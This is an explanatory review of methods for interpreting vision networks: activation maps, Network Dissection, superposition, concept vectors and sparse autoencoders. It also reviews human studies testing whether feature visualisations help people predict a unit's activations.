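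Averaging can also blend unrelated features, because vectors that are close on the map can be far apart in the full space. Suppose a cell contains equal numbers of two kinds of vector, (10, 0) for fur and (0, 10) for carpet. Their average is (5, 5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with either kind. The generated image might show a furry carpet, although none of the photographs contained one. UMAP tends to place outliers inside clusters, so some cells probably mix unrelated vectors.

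In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) raised this objection and grouped the vectors in the full space instead. Their program sorts the vectors by length into overlapping bands, finds dense groups within each band, and links groups that share vectors. The resulting graph can have branches and loops. For each group, users can compare the image generated from the average vector with images generated from individual vectors. If the average shows a furry carpet but the individual vectors show either fur or carpet, the average is misleading.

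Grouping in the full space also has drawbacks. DBSCAN, the method Rathore and colleagues used, can leave many vectors ungrouped, as the related HDBSCAN did with a ResNet-50. Carter and colleagues had tried DBSCAN and two versions of k-means, and judged the resulting images harder to interpret than those from the grid. Their judgement was subjective, and an image can be easy to interpret without being accurate.

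### Maps of units and learned features in 2025 and 2026

Several recent maps give each unit or learned feature its own point, so they have no grid cells to average over. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For each unit, they collected the pictures that activated it most, cropped them to the relevant part, and ran the crops through a variant of CLIP. They averaged the resulting vectors (30 pictures per unit were enough) and placed the averages with UMAP. Two units are therefore close together if their top pictures have similar average vectors, even if the units are never active at the same time.

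Because CLIP models match pictures with text, users can search the map by typing a word. More than 100 units in the ResNet were related to dogs, while none matched Angus or Hereford cattle. The shared space also lets users compare layers and networks, which activation atlases don't allow. One ResNet-50 used the same mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. Another ResNet-50, trained for longer, had a separate feature for the dog.

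Averaging can mislead here too. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the average of its top pictures may lie between the two and describe neither. Dreyer and colleagues therefore calculate the average cosine similarity between a unit's top pictures, and a low value is a sign that the unit's point on the map is unreliable. The same calculation would be a useful check on the cells of an activation atlas. Units with similar pictures may also play different roles. For example, the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish may have similar CLIP embeddings but support different classes.

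*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps features instead of units. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 to approximate each patch vector as a combination of about eight features from a set of 32,000. Their interactive map, DinoVision, uses UMAP to place the features by direction. Clicking on a point shows where in a picture the feature is active, along with an image generated by starting from a photograph that activates it strongly. Lines can link features that often occur together, which restores some of the information about combinations that an activation atlas loses.

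Fel and colleagues warn against reading much into the large-scale clusters on this map. They also made PCA maps of the 500 features most important for each of three tasks, with 500 random features as a control. The features for outlining objects formed an arc and those for judging depth formed two groups, while those for classification were scattered widely. The random features showed no structure, so PCA alone is unlikely to have produced the arc and the groups.

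Distances between feature directions can mislead in other ways. Some pairs of DINOv2 features point in opposite directions and seem to be two ends of one scale, but a map based on cosine similarity shows them as unrelated. In many sparse autoencoders, the features are also almost at right angles to one another, which gives UMAP little information for arranging them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies models of single cells, reports that UMAP produced a shapeless cloud from the learned directions, and instead uses a graph that links features active at the same time.

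Training a sparse autoencoder again with a different random seed can change the features it finds. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), which introduces an interactive viewer for four vision-language models, found that only the most heavily used features reappeared consistently. A rare feature on such a map may therefore reflect one training run of the autoencoder more than the network. To make their features more stable, Fel and colleagues required each one to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

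A single point on a map may also be too little to represent one feature. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder that groups directions into blocks, so that each feature has several coordinates. In DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions typically used two to four. In InceptionV1, earlier researchers had described some units as separate detectors for curves at different angles. The study found that these units draw on one continuous block, in which position varies smoothly with the angle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder splits the same block into several features, which would appear as separate points on a map.

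Each block can have its own small map. Fel, Kowal and Byun show this for an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They generated an image at each point of a grid in the block for cups of coffee. The milk pattern, spoon position and cup design changed gradually from one image to the next. Here the grid lies inside the feature's own space, so neighbouring images come from neighbouring activations, but a flat grid still leaves out part of a block with three or four dimensions.

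*DisParQ* (2026), a method for finding features that correspond to parts of objects, comes with a viewer that uses galleries instead of a map. For each feature, it shows the strongest, typical and weakest matches among real pictures, the classes in which the feature appears most, and the features that most often occur with it. Users lose the overview that a map gives, but they can see weak matches that a single generated image would hide, and they can't be misled by unrelated features placed close together on a map.

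## Are single units or combinations of units easier to interpret?

A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars is hard to describe, even when its visualisations are clear. One alternative is to interpret directions, which are weighted combinations of units. If *h* is a layer's activation vector for a picture, the activation along a direction *v* is the dot product *v* · *h*. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers can therefore collect top pictures or generate images for directions as they do for units, and compare how easy the two are to interpret. Early comparisons gave conflicting results.

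### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked held-out images by the activation of a single unit, then by the activation along a random direction in the same layer. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, and showed the top images from each ranking.

The rows of pictures looked equally coherent for single units and random directions. In the digit network, the top pictures for one unit were mostly 2s, apparently because of a straight diagonal stroke. The top pictures for one random direction were also 2s, with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the pictures in each row also seemed to share a subject or a visual property, for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the information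 lies in the activation space as a whole.

The experiment shows that a coherent row of top pictures does not prove that a unit is special. The experiment is weaker evidence that units and random directions are equally interpretable, because the paper shows only a few rows and gives no score for coherence. Top pictures may also look alike for almost any direction. Two pictures with nearly the same activation vector have nearly the same dot product with every direction, so if one ranks near the top, the other probably does too. A coherent row may therefore show only that the layer gives similar pictures similar activations, which nearest-neighbour retrieval already shows.

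### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units on a whole labelled dataset instead of judging their top pictures by eye. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The method then scores each convolutional unit:

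1. Run every picture through the network and keep the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked area and the concept's area, and divide by the number that lie in either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
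5. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04.

For example, if a unit marks 300 pixels, dogs cover 500 and the two areas share 100, the IoU is 100/700, or 0.14. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. But the 0.5% threshold limits how high the IoU can be. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a unit that never fires outside it can reach only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks.

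They also had people check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In conv5, one group of raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. A second group accepted the human descriptions for 91% of these units and the automatic labels for 71%. In conv1, the figures were 82% and 37%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns that conv1 units detect.

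To compare single units with combinations of units, Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 conv5 activations at each position by a random rotation matrix *Q*. Each of the 256 resulting numbers is a random weighted combination of the original activations. A rotation preserves every distance between activation vectors, so nearest neighbours and t-SNE affinities stay the same. It also loses no information, since the next layer could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of *Q*.

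After the rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer different concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the number should have stayed about the same.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of matches fell in both. They also retrained a scene network's fully connected layers on its pool5 activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the originals. The rotation therefore made the layer harder to interpret without making it noticeably less useful for classification.

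Their examples suggest why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The top patches for one random combination consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. A combination can therefore look coherent in its top patches and still match the concept poorly in the rest of the dataset.

Network Dissection cannot identify concepts that are missing from Broden, and it needs a feature map, so it does not apply to fc6 or fc7. It also keeps only the best label for each unit, which can hide that a unit responds to more than one concept. One GoogLeNet unit in the study responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets.

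How well units match concepts also depends on the network's design and training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of matched concepts in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggest that this technique makes it easier for training to rotate the activation space. When they removed the fully connected layers and widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units, the layer matched many more concepts at similar accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

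The rotation test compares units only with random directions, and a carefully chosen direction might be easier to interpret than a single unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that some combinations of a few units in convolutional classifiers scored higher on an automated index of interpretability than the units they contained. The two findings are compatible because a random direction mixes all 256 units of conv5 and is usually harder to interpret than one of them, while a well-chosen mixture of two or three may be easier.

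### Polysemantic units and superposition

AlexNet's fully connected layers seem to contain many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. For one fc6 unit, Nguyen and colleagues generated a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image the search started from. The images generated for other units showed a single clear subject, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

A direction can separate kinds of image that a single unit mixes. Suppose a layer has two units, and cat faces produce the activations (3, 3) while cars produce (3, 0). Unit 1 has an activation of 3 for both, so its top pictures include both. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives 3 − 3 = 0 for cat faces and 3 − 0 = 3 for cars, so it responds only to cars, which neither unit does on its own.

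Here, two units represent two features, but a network may need to represent more features than a layer has units. Superposition is the idea that it does so by giving each feature its own combination of units. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues call this a leading explanation for polysemantic units.

Suppose flowers produce (0, 3), so the two units now represent three features. The table shows the outputs of three simple detectors applied to the activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, with negative results replaced by zero, as in a ReLU.

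| Picture | Activations | Car detector: *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Flower detector: *h*₂ − *h*₁ | Cat detector: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flowers | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Car beside flowers | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each detector works when only one thing is present, but a car beside flowers produces the same activations as a cat face, so no detector can distinguish them. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It also works better with more units, because a space with thousands of dimensions can contain a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions.

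Overlapping directions cause little trouble if their features rarely occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure interference by multiplying the overlap between two directions by the average product of the two features' activations. For example, if the directions for cats and cars overlap heavily but no picture contains both, the interference is zero.

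Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on the words people have for what it detects. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept, even if no human word covers it. For example, the fc6 unit that responds to turtles and scuba divers seems to mix two things unless people describe both as "underwater".

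### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can learn a direction from examples. To find one for stripes, they collect pictures with and without stripes, compute their activation vectors, and train a linear probe to separate the two groups. The probe's weights, one for each unit, form the concept activation vector. The original method, TCAV, then calculates the share of a class's pictures, such as pictures of zebras, for which a small step in this direction would raise the class's logit.

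The direction a classifier learns for a concept depends on the counterexamples. In the two-unit layer, cars (3, 0) and cat faces (3, 3) differ only in the second activation, so a classifier trained to separate them learns the direction (0, −1). This direction means "not a cat face" and gives a blank picture the same score as a car. If half of the counterexamples are blank pictures with activations (0, 0), the best separating direction becomes (1, −1), which scores cars higher than both cat faces and blank pictures.

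In a large layer, it is easy to find directions that mean nothing. With 4,096 activations and 100 pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, including groups chosen at random. Checking that a direction is meaningful therefore requires testing it on new pictures and comparing its score with the scores of directions trained on random groups.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, point out two further limits of TCAV. The user has to supply the examples, so the method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. It also produces one score for a whole class, without showing where in a picture the concept appears.

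### Matrix factorisation

Factorisation finds directions without labels. The program stacks the activation vectors of many pictures, or of many positions in a convolutional layer, into a matrix *A* with one vector per row. It then searches for two smaller matrices whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *U* *V*.

Each row of *V* is a direction, and each row of *U* gives the amount of every direction in one picture. The user chooses the number of directions, usually far fewer than the number of units. PCA is one such factorisation and requires the directions to be at right angles. Non-negative factorisation instead requires every entry of *U* and *V* to be zero or more, which suits activations after a ReLU. This also makes the results easier to read, because directions can only add to one another. Costa and Tolooshams name ACE, ICE and CRAFT as concept-finding methods that fit this scheme. ACE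 cuts pictures into segments and clusters their activations.

A good approximation is not enough to show which directions are right. If the data contain only cat faces (3, 3) and cars (3, 0), the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) reproduce everything exactly, using one direction per picture. The original units, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do so too, but a cat face needs both. Another criterion is needed to select the description that people find simpler.

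### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder favours descriptions that use few features at a time, and it usually has more features than the layer has units. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, the encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature activations *a*, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct *x*:

*a* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec.

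The *W*s are tables of weights and the *b*s are constants. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations. In the two-unit layer, with directions of length 1 for cats, cars and flowers, the autoencoder can describe a cat face with the cat feature at 4.24 or with the car and flower features at 3 each. The penalty is lower for the cat feature alone, because 4.24 is less than the combined activation of 6. For the same reason, the autoencoder would wrongly use the cat feature for a car beside flowers.

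The number λ sets the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. If *x* lies exactly along one feature's direction, at a strength of 3, and the feature's activation is *a*, the loss is (3 − *a*)² + λ*a*. This is lowest at *a* = 3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The activation is therefore 2.5 when λ = 1, 1 when λ = 4, and zero when λ is 6 or more. A strong penalty weakens every feature and removes faint ones, while a weak penalty allows many features to jointly reconstruct the input.

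A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest feature activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. It has no sparsity penalty to shrink the activations it keeps, but it uses the same number of features for a plain blue sky as for a crowded street.

Sparsity does not guarantee features that match human concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three common failures:

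- **Splitting:** several features share one concept. For example, "dog" might become a feature for each breed.
- **Absorption:** a general feature stays silent in cases that a more specific one covers, so a dog feature might not respond to spaniels.
- **Composition:** things that often occur together merge into one feature.

Naming the features also introduces errors. Usually a person or a language model looks at the pictures that activate a feature most and guesses what they share. Ferrando and colleagues compared this with a method that adds the feature to the activations for a blank picture and has a language model describe the result. They examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in quality. When the top pictures came with heatmaps of the feature's activation, the language model named an animal for 125 features that responded to the background. Hiding the parts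 of the pictures where the feature was inactive reduced this to about 20.

In a vision transformer, a feature can be active at one patch because of pixels in a distant patch, since self-attention mixes information between patches. Kim and colleagues therefore trace each feature back to the pixels that caused its activation.

### Tests against annotated concepts

In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues tested whether the features match concepts that people had labelled. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the outputs of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. The labelled pictures came from CUB, a set of bird pictures with attributes such as wing colour and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with object labels.

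They compared the pictures in which a feature was active with those in which the attribute was present, using the F1 score. If *P* is the share of the feature's pictures that have the attribute, and *R* the share of the attribute's pictures in which the feature is active, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose 100 birds have red wings. One feature is active for half of them, another is active for the other half, and neither is active for any other bird. Each feature alone scores 0.67. To allow for such splitting, Klotz and colleagues combined up to three features and counted the attribute as present if any of them was active, so the pair in this example would score 1. These combinations did better than single features for every kind of autoencoder.

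This rule would not help if one feature detects stripes and another detects bellies, because recognising a striped belly requires both to be active. Zhang and colleagues study such combinations and prove that they also have limits. In a standard autoencoder, the region where a group of features is active together is always convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A group therefore cannot pick out a concept exactly if activation vectors for other things lie between those for the concept.

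A match could also arise because two things tend to occur together. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one object from a scene. They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected.

The baselines were an autoencoder with random weights and a set of random activations. Both matched the labels clearly less well than trained autoencoders did, and their scores on the edited pictures fell almost to zero. Some existing measures failed to separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones in this way. The monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the pictures that activate a feature, barely differed between the two. Szegedy and colleagues had similarly found coherent top pictures for random directions. Another measure, which checks whether pictures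 keep the same neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

The trained features still matched the attributes much less well than linear probes on the original activations did, so the activations contained the information but the autoencoders had not isolated it in a few features. This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on the labels and the autoencoders were not. The results also don't show whether features are better than single units, because the baselines were probes and random features.

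More features did not reliably help. A larger set is more likely to contain a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. For TopK autoencoders on birds, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend a moderate number of features.

### Do the usual measures agree?

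Annotating concepts takes a lot of work, so most researchers use measures that need no labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether such measures agree. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on patch vectors from three vision transformers and three image datasets, for a total of 27 combinations.

They also adapted a score from language model research that tests whether an explanation of a feature predicts its activations. The program divides each picture into 16 squares and captions each one. A language model reads the captions and feature activations for five pictures that strongly activate the feature, and proposes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the activations for ten other pictures, five of which are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

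| Autoencoder | Features active per patch | Variance reconstructed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing whichever best accounts for the part of the activations not yet reconstructed. All three kinds reconstructed the activations well, but their explanation scores were low to moderate, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that people can understand the features.

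The study compared seven measures, including reconstruction, sparsity, the monosemanticity score and the explanation score. Of the 21 pairs, only three had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what theory predicts. For example, sparser autoencoders had feature directions that overlapped more, but under the usual hypothesis, sparse features should have directions almost at right angles. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the explanation score correlated strongly with any other measure.

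To check the explanation score, Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same tasks as the language model for two features, one for branches and one for water. People's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 pictures (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This supports the score, but two features are a very small sample. When the researchers shuffled the captions among the patches, the score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry useful information. They also leave some out, so a feature for a subtle texture could score badly because no caption mentions that texture.

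The disagreement between measures is a good reason not to rely on any one of them, but it is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. In the first row of the table, half of the features were active for every patch, so they were not very sparse. With only three kinds of autoencoder, differences between the kinds could produce or hide many of the correlations.

### Stability between training runs

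The units of a trained classifier are fixed, but its sparse autoencoder features depend on a second round of training. Costa and Tolooshams cite several studies in which repeated runs produced different features. The same happened with the rarer features of the vision-language models described earlier.

In experiments mostly on language models, Costa and Tolooshams found that autoencoders with tightly constrained encoders learned less overlap between features that are active together than autoencoders with more flexible encoders did. Some of the geometry researchers observe may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

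A simple check is whether the same feature directions appear in two training runs. A feature that appears in both could still be hard to interpret, so this check complements tests against labels.

### Results for convolutional classifiers

The tests by Klotz and Chiaburu used vision transformers, so their scores may not carry over to convolutional classifiers. The best-studied convolutional case is InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five main layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. Gorton took training vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet picture, favouring positions with strong activations because most positions show background and produce weak ones.

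Some polysemantic units separated into simpler features. One unit in an early layer, which earlier researchers could not categorise, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped textures. Another unit responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder found one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Gorton looked at pictures from ten levels of activation to avoid judging only by the strongest examples.

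The clearest results are for curves. Earlier researchers had found units that detect curves at particular angles, but there were gaps between those angles. Gorton measured how features responded to artificial curves and found some that matched the known units and new ones that filled several of the gaps. This is stronger evidence than a set of images that strongly activate each feature, because the artificial curves vary only in angle and radius.

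One unit in the layer mixed3b responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. With stronger sparsity penalties, the feature for both curves activated less and the other two activated more, which suggests that the feature for both was a flaw in the autoencoder.

Gorton considers these selected examples representative but did not test this systematically. They also come from early layers, where the features are simple shapes and textures. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined the deeper layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Each of these layers contains parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the study found that the features in a branch tend to specialise.

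Specialisation is only partial, at least in mixed3b. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of that layer together, the most specialised feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, and many features were spread across branches. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of a feature, just as a single unit can.

Even one direction per feature may not be enough for curves. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues found a continuous block behind InceptionV1's curve units. Three components account for 89% of the variation in this block, and they repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees as a curve turns. Some curve units respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues explain that such a unit is responding to the component that repeats every 180 degrees, although it could look polysemantic.

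The block method was also tested on artificial activation vectors, built by adding up points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Blocks of directions recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The artificial data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the gap may be smaller in a real classifier.

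## Do the visualisations help people predict a network's responses?

People often judge units by whether a picture makes sense to them, but a picture that makes sense can still mislead. For example, the image generated for a unit may clearly look like a dog's face even though the unit responds only to brown fur and ignores the eyes and nose. Researchers have therefore tested whether visualisations help people predict activations they have not seen.

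In the most common test, participants look at example pictures for a unit and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. In a harder version, the two test pictures are copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and participants choose the copy that activates the unit more. The network's activations determine the right answer, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Both tests are stricter than asking participants to rate how clear an image is, because someone who misreads an image can still rate it as very clear.

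People may beat 50% without knowing anything about the unit, so the tests also need a control group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If people score 67% with a visualisation and 60% without one, the visualisation is worth 7 percentage points, not 17.

### Generated images and photographs

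In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used the two-photograph test on channels of InceptionV1. Participants usually saw nine examples of what activated a channel most and nine of what activated it least. The examples were either photographs or images generated by Olah and colleagues' frequency-based method. The two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

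| Examples shown | Participants | Accuracy with generated images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most and nine least activating | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine most and nine least activating | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One most activating | 23 | 65% | 73% |

Without any examples, people scored close to chance, so both the visualisations and the photographs helped. But the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs.

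The test pictures were photographs, which might seem to give example photographs an unfair advantage over generated images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural pictures. This is a good answer for most uses of a classifier, although a generated image could still be better at showing which part of a photograph matters.

People who knew convolutional networks did about as well as people who didn't, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones. Some channels were much easier than others, and the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

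### Which part of the photograph matters?

Generated images are supposed to isolate what a unit responds to, which photographs of whole objects can't easily do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs. They moved a 90 × 90 pixel square over a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and kept the two covered copies that activated it most and least. Participants then had to choose which copy produced the higher activation.

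The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, and each saw only one kind of example.

| Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the key region | 66–67% |

Every kind of example helped a little, and no kind was significantly better than another. This was true even when everything except the most important patch was blurred, which practically points to the answer in each example. Two rules that ignore the unit each reached 63%: choose the copy whose main object is still visible, or choose the copy whose square hides the area with the least contrast. People shown generated images therefore did only about 4 points better than a simple rule.

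Carelessness among participants probably doesn't explain the result, since the two researchers who designed the test took it themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The square may be part of the problem, since it is too large to hide an eye without hiding much of the face. Accuracy also tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO, a newer frequency-based method, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They gave a similar test to 174 people, using class units from a VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People chose correctly significantly more often with MACO's images than with those of the older frequency-based method. Their accuracy with the older method's images did not differ significantly from their accuracy with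 no images. The transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

This is encouraging, but class units are a special case. Someone who recognises a shark in the generated image can use general knowledge of sharks to guess which part of a photograph matters. A unit in the middle of the network may respond to something that has no name, in which case recognising it helps less.

### The tests of VITAL

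Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising a single one, with 58 volunteers and three tasks:

1. Given a class name, rate from 1 to 5 how well each generated image shows it.
2. Given photograph patches that strongly activate an inner unit, rate how well each generated image matches them.
3. Given only a generated image, describe it in a word or a short phrase.

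VITAL did best on all three tasks. For the third, a program scored how close each description was in meaning to the true class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods. The lowest 5% of descriptions scored below about 0.5 for VITAL's images and below about 0.25 for the other methods' images.

The first two tasks measure resemblance more than understanding. In the first, people are given a class name, so they know what to look for. In the second, they see the same kind of patches that VITAL uses to build its images. The third task is more demanding because people get no such hints, but they can name the object in an image and still be unable to predict how the network will respond to a new photograph.

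An additional test with 42 people followed the MACO study's procedure and used a ResNet-50. DeepInversion, an earlier method, works only for classes.

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Frequency-based search | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These percentages come from few answers. Each person seems to have answered once per method for class units, so MACO's 92.9% would be 39 correct answers out of 42. For inner units, VITAL would have 120 correct answers out of 126 and MACO 112. The test compared generated images only with one another, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's images are more useful than photographs.

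### Do newer networks have clearer units?

Larger networks could be easier to interpret because they have more units to divide among their features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the test with two photographs again to compare nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about a million. More than 1,900 people took part in the experiment, which covered 767 units.

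People scored about 80% for every network when shown photographs as examples, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Generated images were again less helpful than photographs, even for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes, though they helped more for that network than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The 80% accuracy also depended on an easy choice between the most and least activating pictures. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme pictures, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with generated images. The visualisations had helped people recognise what activates a unit most, but helped much less with the rest of its range. Units that were easy to predict in the first test were not reliably easy in the second.

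Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can also succeed at the test by elimination. They replaced the most activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could use the least activating examples to rule out one of the test photographs. For example, if the least activating examples all show corn and one test photograph does too, the other is probably the answer.

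The 2023 scores were 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer, so the ResNet seemed slightly easier to interpret. But the ResNet scored 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26 points above its own, which reverses the order. Elimination cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs over generated images, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they left out the least activating examples.

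#### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two other tasks. In one, participants saw a MACO image for a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other task, they described the feature in their own words.

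The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value below the average. A click above the average scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

If 60% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 90% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875. A click at exactly the average value scores 0.5. Random clicks would average 0.45 in this example, and less for a feature confined to a small spot.

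The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. The two ViTs among them were trained as ordinary classifiers. The table gives the location scores out of 100.

| Network | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
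| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about them. This is strong evidence against judging a visualisation by how clear it feels.

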